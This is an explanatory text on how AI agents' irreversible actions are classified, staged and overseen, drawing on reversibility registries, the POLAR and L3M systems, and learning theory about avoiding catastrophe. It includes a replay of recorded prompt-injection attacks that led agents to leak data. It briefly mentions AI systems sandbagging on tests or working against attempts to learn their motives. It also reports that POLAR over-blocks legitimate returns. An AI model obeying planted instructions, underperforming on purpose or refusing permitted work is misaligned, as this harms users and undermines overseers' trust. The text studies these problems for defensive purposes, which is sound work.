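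### Impossible or merely inconvenient

People could often carry out these actions in stages if someone paid for it, as they could have with Cloudflare's security rules.

Even gene drives may allow a local trial if they are redesigned. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) proposes splitting a drive into a chain of elements, each of which helps the next one spread. Nothing helps the first element, so it gradually dies out, then the second stops spreading, and so on until the drive is gone. The researchers modelled five populations in a row and released carriers in the first. An ordinary drive took over all five. A three-element chain almost took over the first, reached about 80% in the second and 20% in the third, and barely affected the last two. A trial would still need a lot of empty space around it, and it would test the daisy-chain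 drive rather than the ordinary one.

Staging an action is inconvenient rather than impossible if a principal with unlimited money and staff, but no extra time or authority, could design a suitable first step. That step must expose only part of the target, produce a relevant result before the next step, leave the principal able to stop, and still serve the action's purpose. By this test, staging the read-only switch in the table is merely inconvenient, since the firm could pay someone to split the database in two. Staging the disclosure of the trade secret is impossible, because a competitor cannot be made to forget the first half at any price. The buyer cannot stage the bid for the warehouse, although the seller could change that by extending the auction. Staging the action on the ocean is also impossible, because money cannot make the ocean respond faster.

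The condition about purpose is needed because people can nearly always take some other action in stages instead. The shop's owner could sign a one-year lease, which might well be wiser, but would learn only a little from a good first year about the other nine.

When staging is merely inconvenient, the firm can compare the cost with the benefit. Suppose the firm with the old customer records sees a 5% chance that the agent has marked them badly wrong. In that case, deleting them all would cost £100,000 and deleting the first batch £1,000, and a check of that batch would reveal the fault four times out of five. Staging then saves an average of

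0.05 × 0.8 × £99,000 = £3,960.

If the check costs £800, the firm should pay for it. If it saves the £800 and deletes everything at once, it turns a deletion it could have staged into a one-shot action, and it can catch mistakes only before it starts.

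## Classifying an agent's actions before it takes them

A tool call that deletes all the old customer records has to be caught before it runs, but it may be surrounded by hundreds of harmless ones. Nobody can inspect every call a busy agent makes, so several research groups have written programs that classify the calls, let the harmless ones run and hold back the rest.

### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi give each tool call a reversibility class, a label for how fully its effects can be undone, who can undo them and what that would take. The examples come from their own list of tools.

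| Class | What the principal can do afterwards | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | The agent acts alone | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Put the old state back exactly, without help and before outsiders see the new one | The agent acts, then notifies someone | Saving a version in Git |
| R2, compensable | Reach an acceptable equivalent by a known further action at a bounded cost | The agent asks, or spends from a budget approved in advance | Creating a database table |
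| R3, hard to recover | Recover only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | The agent asks every time | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Neither recall the effect nor compensate for it | The agent never acts alone | Sending content to outsiders |

A person can still authorise an action rated R4. R3 also covers any change to access, passwords, availability or physical things, even if it is easy to reverse. Switching a stock database to read-only would probably be rated R3 for that reason.

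A class describes what happens if the call works as requested, so it does not cover faulty tools. If a call has several effects, its class is that of the worst one.

### One edit through the classifier

Suppose an agent is about to change the delivery date in a draft contract, using a tool that edits text files. The classifier starts with the registry, which lists each tool with a class and a reason for it. The class is based on the broadest thing the tool can do. Here that is editing a file with no saved copy, which is R4.

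The classifier then checks the arguments, the details that the agent passes to the tool. The editing tool has an option that shows the proposed change without making it, and a call that uses this option drops to R0. The call in the example would make the change, so it stays at R4.

A rule that lowers an action's class has to match one specific safe form, not just check that a dangerous word is missing. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes something.

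The classifier then applies any overrides that the firm has set up for its own systems. In this case, the firm has declared that it saves a copy of every private draft before an edit, and has stated how it restores the copy and how long it keeps it. Once the system confirms that it has saved this draft, the call becomes R1, and the agent makes the edit and tells someone afterwards. If the copy fails, the call goes back to R4 and waits for a person. The firm can't use an override to lower the class of a disclosure, because people who have read the information still know it after a backup is restored. The classifier also has to rely on the firm's claims that the copy is complete and that no outsider can see the draft.

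If the registry had no entry for the editing tool, the classifier could use the tool's own annotations. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. MCP lets a tool's maker mark the tool as read-only, destructive or dealing with the outside world. If the firm trusts the maker, a read-only tool gets R0 and an outward-facing one gets R4. Among the remaining tools, destructive ones get R3 and the others get R1. A tool with neither a registry entry nor trusted annotations gets R4.

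### How reliable the labels are

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. Waghmare and Sufi put 333 of them (62.1%) in R0 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are R4.

These labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools, including every tool in R1 and R2. He rated 148 of them, agreeing with the registry on 75, choosing a more severe class for 67 and a milder one for six.

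Sufi agreed with the registry on 58 of the 68 tools labelled R0 or R4, the two ends of the scale, but on only 17 of the 80 rated tools in between. He confirmed the label for only one of the 31 tools in R1, the class that lets an agent change something first and report it later. If he is right, the registry would let agents use the other 30 without the approval they should need. Some of the disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change, who could carry out the recovery, or whether a possible failure should count.

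But the review is weak evidence in either direction. Sufi is one of the registry's two creators, and for 139 tools he approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. The AI also made mistakes, such as suggesting R0 for a browser search tool because it overlooked an option to write the results to a file. A plan to have three people rate the tools was not carried out. Waghmare and Sufi therefore refuse to treat the 51% match rate as a measure of accuracy.

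They also compared the registry with the makers' annotations for 481 tools and found 118 differences. The annotations gave the more severe class for 85 tools and the milder one for 33. For 61 tools, the difference determines whether the agent has to ask first. An agent following the annotations would ask about 41 tools that the registry allows without asking, but would not ask about 20 for which the registry requires it. Ten of those 20 are annotated as read-only but classed as R4 in the registry. None of the R2 tools matched, because the annotations cannot express compensation.

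The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 checks. Waghmare and Sufi derived those answers from the classifier's own rules, so the checks show only that the program follows its rules.

### Replaying recorded attacks

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message for an agent to read and obey. Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public collections of test tasks. The testers had planted such instructions in 949 of the runs, and the attack reached its goal in 47. In 29 of those 47, the researchers could identify the action that carried out the attack. They then worked out where different approval rules would have stopped the agent.

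| Rule | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 | Stops in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard tracks what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless the firm has approved all the destinations in advance. It caught 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and added only nine stops.

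The 11 actions that only the guard stopped all came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, and stopping them depended on counting a web page fetch as a possible leak. That is reasonable, because the requested address can contain stolen text, which the website's owner then receives. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard stopped 18 actions, the same as the simpler rule. The sample of 29 runs is also small, and it isn't random. Even if it were random, a guard that misses nearly one attack in ten would have a one in twenty chance of stopping all 29.

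There are only nine extra stops because the read/write rule already triggers so many questions. Under the guard, only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a question. A recording also can't show whether a person would have refused, or what the agent would have tried next.

Saving copies hardly reduced the number of stops. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 qualified for the R1 override, so the saved copies would have spared people 15 questions. Only one of these was in ordinary work, and the other 14 were in runs attacked with planted instructions.

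### Searching for a way back

A registry needs someone to judge every tool. Older research tried to have the program work out which actions were reversible. In classical planning, an action counts as reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) penalised an agent for actions that left it unable to reach states it could otherwise have reached. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a program to guess which of two observations came first. A vase is reliably whole before it is broken, so a change whose direction is easy to guess is probably hard to reverse. These methods suited agents that could practise in a simulated world, where their mistakes did no real damage.

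Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, return to the planners' idea. A person records which tool undoes which other tool, how confident they are in this and what the reversal loses, such as a cancellation fee. Before each call that would change something, POLAR searches these records for a complete way back and scores every step in it:

- an exact reversal scores w, the recorded confidence, which is at most 1;
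- a compensation scores w × (1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the share lost;
- a step that uses up something irreplaceable or reaches outsiders scores 0.

Another class, conditional reversals, scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The sequence gets the lowest score among its steps, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

Suppose an airline's agent wants to move a passenger to a later flight and add a suitcase. The airline can remove the suitcase again with a score of 0.99. Moving the passenger back has a confidence of 0.9 and loses 5% in fees, so it scores

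0.9 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.855.

The weakest step scores 0.855, so POLAR allows both changes. If the fee were 15%, the score would be 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, and POLAR would refuse. The confidence and fees in this example are made up, but Kang and colleagues recorded two scores for compensable actions, 0.855 and 0.81.

Scoring a plan by its weakest step allows one irreversible step to block the whole plan. It also gives ten reversals that each lose 5% the same score as one such reversal. POLAR adds up the losses, but only to choose between methods of reversal that have already passed its check.

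Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR raised the average task completion score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, it raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered those of the two strongest. Scores on the shop tasks usually fell, by as much as 0.24, and the tools POLAR blocked most often there were those for returning and exchanging goods. Customers who ask for a return want the agent to process it, whether or not it can be reversed.

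In another test, with one model on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed almost all the recorded ways to undo a change, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, so there's no evidence that the search helped more than refusing did. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and nobody checked which of the 1,745 blocked decisions would have done damage. A person can at least inspect the recorded way to undo a change easily, but POLAR never tries it out.

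### The reversible share of a toolbox

Zhai and colleagues use four classes: actions that change nothing, reversible ones, compensable ones and irreversible ones. They summarise a task by its reversibility ratio, which is the share of the available tools that fall into the first two classes:

ρ = (tools that change nothing + reversible tools) ÷ all tools.

An AI travel agent might have eight tools: five for searching, one for creating and removing a draft itinerary, one for booking and one for making a final payment. Its ratio is 6/8 = 0.75, counting the five search tools and the draft tool.

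Zhai and colleagues also claim that a run of n actions contains on average at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with an unavoidable cost of reversal. For 40 actions by the travel agent, that would be at least ten on average. But this follows only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often, and it may well search 38 times, book once and pay once. The ratio is useful to know before anyone switches an agent on, but it describes only the agent's tools and can't predict how often the agent will use each one.

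In their experiments, the classes themselves helped repair a task when the user changed the request partway through. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, undoes the work from that point and keeps everything before it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 when restarting from scratch. Both approaches produced about equally good results. When a user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, for example, the agent kept eight steps and compensated for only one.

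### The least reversible effect

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs agents and classifies each tool by how reversible its effects are. Every kind of effect, such as reading files, changing files or using the network, has a fixed limit on how far the system can undo it. A tool is only as reversible as its least reversible effect. If a tool reads a sales report, corrects a figure in it and uploads the result, the upload makes the whole tool irreversible, even if the system could easily restore the figure. The tool's maker may rate it as less reversible than this, but the system won't start if anyone rates it as more reversible.

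As an exception, L3M lets an agent use a tool without review, even when nobody can undo the result, if a person has limited in advance what every effect of the tool can reach. The agent can push code to a named server or fetch pages from a named website because someone has already approved those destinations. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that approving a destination doesn't make every disclosure to it acceptable. A firm may let its agent send invoices to its accountant, but not medical records.

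These methods differ even on actions as common as sending an email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate ordinary apps, classifies a mistaken notification the same way, though the system's undo window marks any effects that the system can't compensate for automatically. Waghmare and Sufi put an email to an outsider in R4, and POLAR's rules give it a score of 0.

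No single class is right for every email an agent sends, because a follow-up correction can fix a wrong meeting time but is useless if the email contained everyone's salaries. Treating every email as R4 leads to needless questions about meetings, but treating every email as compensable is worse because it will sooner or later disclose salaries.

### How often agents do something irreversible

The best measurement from real use is Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls, sampled from other companies' use of Claude through its API. Of these calls, 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of all the calls, and 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for approval.

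Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them. The researchers checked its classifications and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably lower than 73%. Claude also couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

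In the registry, 21.5% of tools are irreversible, while only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample are. The two figures can differ this much because agents may rarely use their irreversible tools. If an agent has ten tools, two of them irreversible, and it makes 992 searches and reads and sends eight emails, then 20% of its tools are irreversible but only 0.8% of its calls. The registry lists each tool once, however often agents use it, while Anthropic's sample gives most weight to agents that make many calls. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times. An agent that makes one large payment a day hardly shows up.

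A small share of calls can still affect a large share of tasks. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would contain at least one with probability

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the share of long tasks that include one is likely lower than it would be if the calls were spread evenly. Anthropic couldn't measure that share because it had no reliable way to tell which calls belonged to the same task.

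Neither figure shows how much is at stake. An agent that makes 999 payments of £10 and one of £1 million has put 99% of the money into 0.1% of its payments. Partnership on AI treats the stakes of an action as a separate factor from its reversibility. Its third factor is how much freedom the agent's design gives it, for instance to choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions. In Anthropic's study, Claude rated risk on a scale from 1 to 10, and gave an average of 1.7 to sending meeting reminders, which nobody can unsend, but 3.6 to installing repairs on live websites, which engineers can often roll back.

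### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose a firm has a file and a backup of it. An agent can safely delete either copy, because the firm can restore it from the other. If the agent deletes both, the file is gone. A classifier that gives each deletion a fixed label of R1 allows both. To catch the second deletion, the classifier has to check whether the other copy still exists at that moment.

To catch disclosures, the classifier needs a record of what the agent has read, as well as the present state. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email. Each action is safe on its own, but together they may leak the passwords. Reading the document doesn't change the firm's files, so the classifier can't tell from the files whether the agent has read it. The session guard keeps a record of what the agent reads and treats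 any outgoing message after any reading as a possible leak.

L3M avoids some of this guesswork by restricting network access. If a step in an isolated program has access to private source code, neither that step nor any later one in the same plan gets a network connection. The agent then can't leak the code through such a connection, whatever it has read, but it also can't do legitimate work that needs both the code and the network.

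Some combinations build up over weeks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that details people share for separate tasks can reveal more when someone combines them. In March, a firm's agent tells a supplier that the firm needs 5,000 parts by June. In April, while working on something else, it mentions to the same supplier that the firm's other source of parts has closed. The supplier now knows it can raise its price. A guard that keeps no record between sessions can't connect the two messages.

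Small financial losses can add up in the same way. If an agent may make any compensable purchase that loses less than £20 on return, it can lose £1,900 over a hundred purchases without asking anyone. The budget for R2 actions should therefore limit the total loss as well as the loss on each purchase.

### A record with the missing questions

Deleting old customer records, telling a competitor a trade secret and emailing clients a reminder could all be classified as R4. Adding a few questions to each action's classification record shows why the firm should treat them differently.

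| | Deleting 100,000 old customer records without a backup | Telling a competitor a trade secret | Emailing a meeting reminder to 12 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility class | R4 | R4 | R4 |
| Can the firm stage it? | Yes, in batches | No | Yes, but it would gain little |
| How many does it affect? | Up to 100,000 customers | Everyone who depends on the firm | 12 clients |
| How soon would an error show? | Within a day, if staff check each batch | Perhaps after months, when a rival product appears | Within hours, when a client replies |
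| What would a mistake cost? | Lost orders and complaints | Possibly the business | A second email |
| Sensible treatment | Approve one batch, check it, then continue | Check everything beforehand | Let the agent send it |

The record should also include who could undo the action and until when, because the time limit only helps if that person notices the problem before it expires. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, is long enough if a customer uses the deleted volume every day. If the volume holds records that an accountant opens once a quarter, the 48 hours will almost certainly pass before anyone notices, and the customer should treat the deletion as irreversible unless someone deliberately checks it in time.

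How quickly a fault is discovered also determines how many people it affects. If an agent sends 500 letters an hour and a fault takes three hours to show, 1,500 faulty letters will have gone out before anyone can stop it. Slowing the agent to 50 letters an hour would cut that to 150, though those letters still could not be unsent. If the first complaint takes a week to arrive, however, slowing the agent for an afternoon would prevent few of the faulty letters.

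Software could fill in part of the record. It can count an email's recipients from the arguments of the call, look up whether a backup exists, and keep a list of what the agent has already read, deleted and spent, so that each call is assessed in light of earlier ones. People would have to estimate how much harm a mistake could do and decide whether they would learn anything from a small first step. When nobody knows an answer, the safe choice is to assume the worst, as the classifier does with unknown tools, but a firm that always does this will soon have to approve even routine actions, such as sending meeting reminders, by hand.

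Waghmare and Sufi suggest that adding more fields could improve their records, but they haven't tested any additional fields. Each field requires another judgement, and their review already shows how much people can disagree about one. The time until an error becomes apparent may be the hardest field to estimate, because firms usually learn it from an error that has already happened.

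## Why learning from mistakes fails when one mistake is final

People can correct an agent only if they have information about how it is doing. A firm often gets this information from the agent's results, which reveal a fault only after it has caused an error. Correcting the fault then helps only if there is something left to improve. If the first error is final, the correction comes too late. Trial and error therefore can't guarantee that an agent will avoid its first final error, however quickly the firm learns.

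An irreversible mistake matters more when it leaves nothing to protect afterward. A firm that leaks one of its fifty trade secrets can't get that secret back, but it can use what it learned to protect the other forty-nine, which it couldn't do if the leaked secret were its only one.

An error can also destroy the means of correcting it. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. Engineers could update the lander's software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update intended to maintain its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including any that might have fixed the antenna. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

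A final error may still be unlikely. As Carlsmith (2024) observes in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, someone who sips poisoned bottled water gets no chance to learn from the mistake, but bottled water is very unlikely to be poisoned. People can also learn without making the error, for instance by asking someone who knows.

### When each mistake is cheap

Learning from mistakes works well when no single mistake costs much. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a situation "low-stakes" if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano argues that if people keep retraining the system, its total loss, compared with a system that has the right aims, should be of the order of

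ρ × k × √T.

T is the number of decisions. ρ (rho) is the largest loss one decision can cause, counting all its later consequences, even if every later decision is right, so it includes irreversible harm. k is the delay before a correction, measured as the number of decisions the system makes before people can use what they learned from one of them.

Suppose £1,000,000 is at stake, one decision can cost at most £1, a correction takes 100 decisions to arrive, and the system makes 10,000 decisions. Leaving out constants, the bound is

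1 × 100 × √10,000 = £10,000,

or 1% of the value at stake. This happens to be no better than simple multiplication, since 10,000 decisions that cost at most £1 each can't lose more than £10,000 anyway. The bound becomes useful once T is larger than k². After a million decisions it allows a loss of £100,000, while a system that got every decision wrong could lose the whole million.

If one decision can lose the entire £1,000,000 and T is again 10,000, the bound is £10 billion, which is ten thousand times the amount that can be lost. Even for a single decision with k = 1, the bound is £1,000,000. It adds no information, because the loss could never exceed that amount anyway.

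The delay in stopping an agent matters as much as the cost of each mistake. If an agent sends 1,500 faulty letters before anyone can stop it, and each letter leads to a £20 refund, the firm could owe £30,000.

Christiano doesn't claim to have proved the bound for modern AI. The standard proof applies to a mathematically simpler learning problem than training a neural network, and it assumes that people can measure exactly how good each decision was. He also warns that low-stakes situations can still go badly wrong if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, because things can deteriorate through many small steps that nobody recognises as mistakes.

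### Why a good average is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. Most learning algorithms in effect try every possible behaviour and keep what works. This is reasonable if actions have no permanent effects, or if somebody returns the learner to its starting point after each attempt.

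*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested in simulation what happens when learners are not reset to a fresh start after each attempt. The environment contained a trap that pulled the learner in, and the researchers made it harder and harder to escape. Learners with resets went on learning. Every method without resets increasingly ended up in the trap, including methods that other researchers had designed for safety or for undoing earlier moves.

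Plaut, Zhu and Russell use a measure that takes final errors into account. They use the word "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. At each step t, the agent's score μₜ is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, provided that none has happened yet. The agent should maximise the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is its chance of getting through all T steps safely.

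Imagine two agents that each perform 1,000 acts. One has a 0.1% chance of a final failure every time. The other is perfectly safe 999 times and certain to fail once. Both have an average score of 99.9%, so someone who looked only at averages would think them equally good. But the product for the second agent is zero, while for the first it is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An agent with a one in 1,000 risk of failure per act has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 acts without a failure. Over 10,000 acts, that chance would fall to less than one in 20,000. To have a 95% chance of completing 1,000 acts without a failure, the agent would need a risk of about one in 19,500 per act.

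An agent can improve in the usual sense, with its average risk per act approaching zero as runs get longer, and still be almost certain to fail. Suppose its risk per act is 1/√T in a run of T acts. In a run of 10,000 acts, that risk is 1%, and the agent has practically no chance of getting through the whole run without failing. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total risk over the run to approach zero, which is much harder to achieve.

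### Asking instead of trying

An agent that can learn about an action only by trying it can't tell beforehand whether the action will turn out well or disastrously. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent ask a mentor for help. At every step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never learns how likely its actions were to avoid catastrophe, because in real life people find out only whether a catastrophe happened. Its "regret" is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

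Another assumption, called "local generalization", is that similar situations call for similar actions. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a different situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a fixed number. An agent that has seen the mentor refund £40 for a pair of shoes can probably refund £42 for another pair, but it should ask before refunding £3,000 for a piano.

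This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks its mentor about a smaller and smaller share of its steps as runs get longer, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%. This holds even when the mentor would certainly have avoided the catastrophe.

The proof splits the situations into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in another. Suppose an agent meets a million situations, spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of those, so it takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions. Because the sections are so narrow, local generalization keeps the average risk of a wrong action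 down to one in 40,000 if L is 1. But after 450,000 wrong actions, the agent has only about a one in 77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

In the worst case, the environment is designed to defeat the agent, but most work isn't like that. Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result for mentors whose way of deciding is simple enough to learn. The agent must know in advance a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's and isn't flexible enough to fit almost any pattern of answers. There is then an algorithm for which both the agent's regret and how often it asks the mentor approach zero as runs get longer.

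The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method, which gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor. The agent asks the mentor occasionally to keep these weights up to date. It also asks whenever the mentor has not shown the action it is about to take in a similar enough situation. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

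People want an agent to get work done as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that have to earn high rewards when their actions permanently affect which situations they meet later. The number of possible situations can be infinite, so an agent can't ask about each one.

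Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent without help can only guess which is which. Some earlier guarantees would count an agent in Hell as a success, because they require only that it do as well as it can from where it is, and in Hell all actions are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and may end up in Heaven. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both approach zero.

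They say themselves that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to judge perfectly how similar two situations are, which nobody knows how to do in general. The number of questions also grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, an agent that takes a million steps would ask about 32,000 questions if one feature were enough, but about 534,000 if it needed ten. A realistic description of an email to a client would need far more than ten. Examples from the mentor before the agent starts work could reduce the number considerably, as Plaut and colleagues suggest, but they leave this to future research.

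### How much a clean test record proves

People can also learn about an agent through rehearsal, meaning that they run the action in an isolated copy of the real setting, where no error is final. If the agent fails each time with probability p, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, people can be 95% confident that p is below

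1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations could still have a true death rate as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A common shortcut for calculating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how medical researchers use this "rule of three" for complications they haven't seen yet.

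Showing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time is not enough if it will perform an irreversible action 1,000 times. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.9% could complete 300 failure-free trials, but it would have only about one chance in 8,400 of performing all 1,000 actions without failing. To be 95% confident that the agent has at least a 95% chance of performing all 1,000 without failing, people would need about 58,400 failure-free trials.

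*CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control programs in simulation, calculates that 45 trials without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing the same thing takes 77 trials if one fails and 105 if two fail.

A test that finds no failures provides less evidence of safety when the failures in question are rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about how often a model gives harmful answers, with one rate twice the other. Suppose both are considered equally likely before a test that yields 520 harmless answers in a row. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%. Safety tests can therefore provide a lot of evidence about common failures, which is why Kaur, who works at a security company's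 research lab, rejects the view that they are close to worthless. But no test of a feasible size is enough for very rare failures.

Developers can usually repair a fault once they have seen it, so they may care more about faults that haven't appeared yet. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. They tested their method on records of nearly 5,000 coding-agent sessions, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance was below 10%. The method counts a kind of failure as known only after it has happened once. That is acceptable in a safe test environment, but in real use an irreversible failure would already have done its damage.

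### Whether past payments inform the next one

Hardly any action is the only one of its kind. A payment may be final, but a firm that has made 10,000 payments knows a lot about what goes wrong with them. If it sends £300 to the wrong supplier and can't get the money back, it can still start checking account numbers before the next payment. On this view, calling each payment a one-shot action greatly understates what the firm knows.

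For most payments this is right. The firm can learn from the series if the payments are alike, it discovers its mistakes in time to improve later payments, and no single loss is ruinous. These are the conditions of the low-stakes setting, with ρ equal to £300. Each payment is still irreversible, but the firm can afford to lose a few.

People can sometimes learn enough from milder cases even when the real act could be disastrous. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, which succeeded on the first try because its engineers had worked on similar, lower-stakes problems until they could be reasonably confident about the landing itself.

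Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to advanced AI. Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but he expects them to learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. Yudkowsky doubts that earlier attempts teach people enough, though he doesn't deny that they teach something. Several commenters on his post concluded that the two sides differ mainly about how much of what people learn from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones, a question that historical analogies can't settle.

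For an agent's actions, past experience can mislead people for several reasons.

The most obvious reason past experience can fail is that the act is new in some way that matters. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser had leaked through a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had plenty of experience with earlier probes, and its engineers could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on Earth.

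Still, a fault that first appears in a real attempt could have been found in a rehearsal, provided the rehearsal included whatever caused the fault. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post thought, for example, that engineers could have caught the Viking error by testing the update on a replica on Earth.

A new act may also be hard to recognize as new. In a medical example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray is normally about as worrying as a 3 mm one. But if the risk of cancer jumped above 3 mm, the two spots would differ in the way that matters, even though they look almost the same. Likewise, a payment to a long-standing supplier may look routine even if the supplier changed its bank account yesterday.

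Conditions can also change between the past acts and the next one. Li and colleagues can correct for this if they know exactly how the mix of tasks has changed. Suppose 10% of a firm's test payments went abroad, but 50% of its future payments will. The firm can then count each failure among the foreign test payments five times. If it tested no foreign payments, it can't make this correction because it has no foreign results to adjust. Li and colleagues call the problem hopeless if the failure rate can change in arbitrary and unknown ways from one act to the next, because past results then contain no information about the next act.

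An adversary can cause such a change deliberately. The calculation for 300 clean trials assumes that failures occur at random with a fixed probability, but a fraudster can look for a kind of request that the agent handles badly and send only that kind. A firm with years of honest invoices on file may still know little about how its agent responds to a forged one. The AI system itself may also be the adversary. Carlsmith considers it particularly important that AI systems might actively work against people's attempts to learn about their motives while the stakes are low, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test.

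The positive theorem of Plaut, Zhu and Russell covers some cases in which an adversary chooses every situation the agent meets. But the adversary can't corrupt the mentor's answers or make an unfamiliar situation look familiar, as a fraudster tries to do by imitating a regular supplier.

Asking for help may not be enough either, because the mentor may not know the answer. The theorems guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that copies them perfectly has the same chance. The same problem arises when an agent asks to sign a contract and the person who must approve it has never seen that kind of contract. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

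Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has nobody to ask but can always decline to act. The agent earns and learns nothing when it declines, while acting can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. Their algorithm acts only in situations fairly close to one where acting is known to be beneficial, and stops where the evidence already shows harm. If the situations keep coming from a fixed source, its average shortfall per step approaches zero.

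Caution stops helping when every situation is very unfamiliar. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 such situations. In one possible world, it earns 1 each time it acts, so always acting earns 1,000. In another, it loses 999 if it acts even once. Declining to act doesn't reveal which world the agent is in, and trying once risks the full loss. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee good results in both worlds.

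## Releasing model weights and dangerous information

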